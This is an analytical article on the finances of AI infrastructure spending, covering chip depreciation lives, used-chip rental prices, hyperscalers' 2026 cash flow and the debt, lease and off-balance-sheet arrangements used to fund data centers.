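Most of the increases came before the largest purchases of AI chips. Alphabet's change reduced its depreciation by $3.9 billion in 2023 and raised its net income by $3.0 billion, according to shittysits's *The Useful Life Question*. In 2022, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed the company's change to software that made its servers more efficient to operate, The Stack reports.

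In January 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its servers' useful life to five and a half years. Amazon said in a filing, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, that technology was developing faster, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". It expected the change to reduce its operating profit by about $700 million that year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). Meta expected its change to save $2.9 billion.

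The companies own different mixtures of equipment, so both decisions could be reasonable. Still, Amazon had lengthened the same estimate only a year earlier, which suggests that even experienced operators find it hard to judge how long equipment will last. The effects were small in 2025, when Amazon's $700 million was less than 1% of its operating profit and Meta's $2.9 billion was about 3.5%. The same changes would have a much larger effect if applied to the equipment they are buying now.

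### Do old chips still earn money?

The companies and their suppliers reply to Burry that customers still pay to use old chips. Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said in November 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the same month that customers had booked all of its A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. When a contract for some newer H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

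Executives have also made remarks that support Burry. Jensen Huang joked in March 2025 that once Nvidia was shipping Blackwell chips in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. Microsoft's accounts assume that it will write its chips off over six years. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told analysts in 2025 that he was wary of buying so many chips of a single generation that the company would spend four or five years writing them off, according to INDmoney's *The $176 Billion AI Accounting Trick*.

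A chip that stays in use for six years can still lose most of its value in three if its owner has to keep cutting the rental price. In the earlier rental example, a chip and its share of the server and building cost $60,000, customers paid $3.50 an hour, and running costs were about $5,000 a year. If the company spread the $60,000 evenly over six years, it would still value the equipment at $30,000 after three. To earn that much after running costs in the remaining three years, it would have to rent out the chip for about $2.14 an hour, or 61% of the original price. If it could get only $1.50, the equipment would earn about $16,500, and the accounts would overstate its value by about 80%.

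Actual rents have at times fallen much further than that. Some cloud companies charged as much as $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023, and by late 2024 small providers were charging about $2. Prices then recovered as computing became scarce again. CoreWeave's renewal was good news for owners of old chips, but it is weak evidence of what they can charge when customers can easily get new ones.

Resale prices could provide better evidence, but few sales of used accelerators are public, and asking prices don't show what buyers pay. Shortages also keep old equipment in service. Meta is extending the life of certain servers from six years to seven because it can't get enough new ones, according to The Technology Express' *Meta Extends Server Lifespan to 7 Years Amid AI Chip Shortage*. Companies in this position might retire old servers much sooner once supply improves.

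Fortune (2026) describes a stricter test from the analyst Brightman, who counts equipment as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, depreciation and the return investors expect. By this measure, he finds that AI hardware lasts far less than five or six years. The test helps judge whether a purchase was worthwhile, but owners decide when to switch off a chip based only on its running costs.

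The evidence so far suggests that six years is a fair estimate of a chip's useful life, but that spreading its cost evenly over those years is too optimistic. Recording more of the cost in the early years would better match the fall in chip rental prices and reduce reported profits while the companies are expanding.

### Meta's third quarter

Meta's results for July to September 2026 look like a warning about AI costs. Revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, but operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion, and the operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion.

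But most of the fall in profit came from a $9.89 billion charge unrelated to AI. Meta recorded it after settling lawsuits by American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have been $22.9 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Q3 2026 without the settlement |
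|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 51.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Costs ($ billion) | 30.7 | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| Operating profit ($ billion) | 20.5 | 13.0 | 22.9 |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

The settlement therefore accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points by which Meta's margin fell. AI accounts for at most the other five. Meta's remaining costs rose 36%, faster than its revenue, but they include staff and smart glasses as well as data centers.

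The fall in Meta's free cash flow, however, came entirely from capital expenditure, which rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Cash from operations rose by nearly $3 billion. The settlement has had little effect on cash so far because Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade. Gerut reports that the final amount depends partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate.

More legal costs may follow. On the day Meta reported its results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal the penalty, which equals about 18% of its planned spending on new equipment and buildings this year. It also faces more trials over young users, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid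 AI race* (2026).

Depreciation will put more pressure on Meta's margin. If two-thirds of its 2026 capital expenditure goes on servers, they will add about $17 billion of depreciation a year at the useful life Meta currently assumes, or roughly 7% of revenue. With a three-year life they would add $31 billion, or 12%. Meta can afford the $17 billion while its revenue grows 26% a year, which brings in an additional $67 billion. If growth slowed to 10%, the $17 billion would use up about two-thirds of the new revenue.

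### Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet

Microsoft's free cash flow was $18.6 billion in the same quarter, down 27% from a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). The company also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders. Its capital expenditure rose 30%, to $45.2 billion, compared with increases of 80% at Meta and 114% at Alphabet. Hood said in July that she expected free cash flow to remain positive through June 2027, Herrera reports.

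Microsoft's accounting makes its advantage look somewhat larger than it is. When it calculates free cash flow, Meta deducts the principal it repays on finance leases (long leases that work like loans), but Microsoft does not. Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds, so part of what it spends on expansion is rent rather than capital expenditure.

About 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes on short-lived equipment such as chips. A year earlier, the share was half. This equipment can start earning money sooner than a new building, but Microsoft will also have to replace it sooner.

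Amazon's free cash flow has fallen furthest. Amazon (2026) reported in February that it fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. In the year to September 2026, it was minus $42.4 billion. Cash from operations rose 29% to $168.3 billion, but spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), an increase of about 82%.

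Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter and minus $9.1 billion in the third. Its position is better than the third-quarter figure suggests. Rijo found that changes in items such as inventory, taxes and unpaid customer bills used up $17.4 billion of cash that quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, perhaps because it now sells complete TPU systems. Without these changes, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion, down from about $21 billion on the same basis a year earlier.

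Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its cash from operations grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If that growth rate holds, Alphabet will need about $90 billion from other sources in 2027. Its shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it reported its results. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, wrote that investors were worried about how Alphabet would pay for its expansion, not about demand.

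None of these companies has to keep building at this rate. Amazon could have avoided negative free cash flow over the past year by spending 20% less on property and equipment. In the latest quarter, Alphabet could have avoided it with an 18% cut and Meta with a 6% cut.

Contracts make quick cuts harder, though. Alphabet has promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other things over the coming years (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

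### Bonds and new shares

The simplest way to cover the gap is to sell bonds, which investors buy in return for interest and repayment on a fixed date. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of them in the third quarter. Its long-term debt was nearly six times as large as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026).

Alphabet has also sold shares to raise money it never has to repay. In June 2026 it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. A year earlier it was buying back its own shares. Selling shares makes Alphabet safer in a downturn, but existing shareholders will get a smaller part of any profit from AI.

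Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027. It could sell these to pay for AI without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control of the company.

### Leases and guarantees

A company can avoid a large upfront payment by leasing a data center. Suppose a $10 billion building costs $1.1 billion a year to lease for 15 years. Buying it would reduce the company's free cash flow by $10 billion in the first year, while leasing would reduce it by $1.1 billion. But the lease payments would total $16.5 billion, because the owner wants a return on its money.

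A company doesn't count leases that haven't started among its debts, although it has already signed the contracts. Alphabet had $130.5 billion of these leases for data centers and energy at the end of September.

Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Typically, a developer wants to build a data center for a young AI company, but banks doubt that the company can pay rent for 15 years. Google promises to pay if the tenant can't, and the banks then lend at a lower rate. The promise costs Google little unless the tenant can't pay.

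These guarantees are five times Alphabet's free cash flow over the past 12 months. Google would probably never have to pay all of them at once, and it might be able to use some of the buildings itself. But tenants are most likely to fail when demand for computing is weak, which is also when Google would have the least use for more data centers.

### Meta's Hyperion

Meta used a more elaborate arrangement for Hyperion, a huge data center campus it is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 it set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl:

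1. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%.
2. Investors lent about $27 billion for the project by buying bonds that pay 6.58% interest and run until 2049.
3. The venture owns the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, and Meta rents them for four years at a time.
4. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta has to make up part of the loss.

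Because Meta doesn't control the venture, it doesn't report the venture's bonds as its own debt. Such deals are called *off-balance-sheet* finance. *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*, a reference page based largely on company filings, says technology companies have moved tens of billions of dollars of construction costs off their balance sheets in similar ways.

The arrangement also lets Meta leave after four years if it no longer needs the campus, and limits what it would then owe. But the bonds pay roughly one percentage point more than Meta's own long-term bonds did at the time, or about $270 million a year in extra interest on $27 billion. Meta also keeps a large part of the risk because it guarantees much of the campus's value. A fair comparison with Alphabet's debt would therefore add most of the $27 billion to Meta's.

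### Oracle and CoreWeave

The four largest companies borrow to build faster than their cash allows, while Oracle and CoreWeave could hardly build at all without borrowing.

Oracle owed about $108 billion in November 2025, after a year in which its free cash flow was minus $13 billion. In February 2026 it said it would raise another $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it by selling shares and similar securities. Oracle's older software business still makes steady profits, which helps it pay interest. But OpenAI accounts for about half of what customers have contracted to pay Oracle, so Oracle's lenders are also relying on OpenAI to pay.

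CoreWeave has nearly $47 billion of debt, about three times its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Much of it is loans secured by both chips and customer contracts. CoreWeave signs a contract with a customer such as Microsoft or OpenAI, borrows money to buy the chips, and repays the loan out of the customer's payments. If the customer pays on time, the lenders can get their money back before the chips become obsolete, so they care more about the customer's finances than about the value of used chips.

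CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its existing debt. At that rate, interest on $47 billion comes to about $3.3 billion a year, or 22% of revenue. If it had to replace all of that debt at 15%, close to what buyers of its ordinary bonds now demand, interest would take 48% of revenue, which no ordinary cloud business could pay for long. CoreWeave won't have to replace all its debt at once, but it needs new loans to keep growing.

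### What higher interest rates change

The table shows the yearly payment needed to repay $10 billion with interest over the life of the asset.

| Interest rate | Chips, 3 years | Chips, 5 years | Building, 15 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | $3.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 7% | $3.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | $4.0 billion | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 15% | $4.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.7 billion |

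Raising the interest rate from 7% to 15% increases the yearly cost of a building by 56%, but the yearly cost of chips that last five years by only 22%. If the chips last three years instead of five, their yearly cost at 7% rises by 56%. So for most of what the AI companies are buying, Burry's question about useful lives matters more than the interest rate.

Higher interest rates would barely affect Amazon. If it had borrowed the $42.4 billion it was short over the past year, a rate increase from 5% to 7% would cost it about $850 million a year, or 1% of its 2025 operating profit. The same increase on CoreWeave's debt would cost about $940 million a year, and CoreWeave has far less profit to pay it from. Higher rates would help the largest companies compete with neoclouds, unless the increase also led investors to demand that all of them spend less.

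### Figures to follow in 2027

Cash from operations will be a good test of whether the spending pays for itself at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. If Amazon's grew another 29%, it would reach about $217 billion, almost enough to cover this year's capital expenditure, but Amazon plans to spend significantly more in 2027. Amazon is on the way to paying for its own expansion if its cash from operations grows faster than its capital expenditure. If the gap between the two widens again while AWS's growth slows, the case for the spending will be much weaker.

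The annual reports that companies publish early in the year will show whether they have changed the useful lives they assign to servers. If Alphabet or Microsoft cut its estimate from six years to four, it would largely be conceding Burry's point, and its yearly depreciation on $100 billion of servers would rise from $16.7 billion to $25 billion. Large write-offs of chips less than four years old would be even stronger evidence for him.

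The best evidence of how long chips stay useful would be the revenue that chips of each age bring in, which cloud companies know but don't publish. If customers could get new chips without waiting and still paid 60% of the original price for three-year-old ones, the useful lives that the companies assume for their chips would be about right. If customers paid 40% or less, the profits that the companies now report would be too high.
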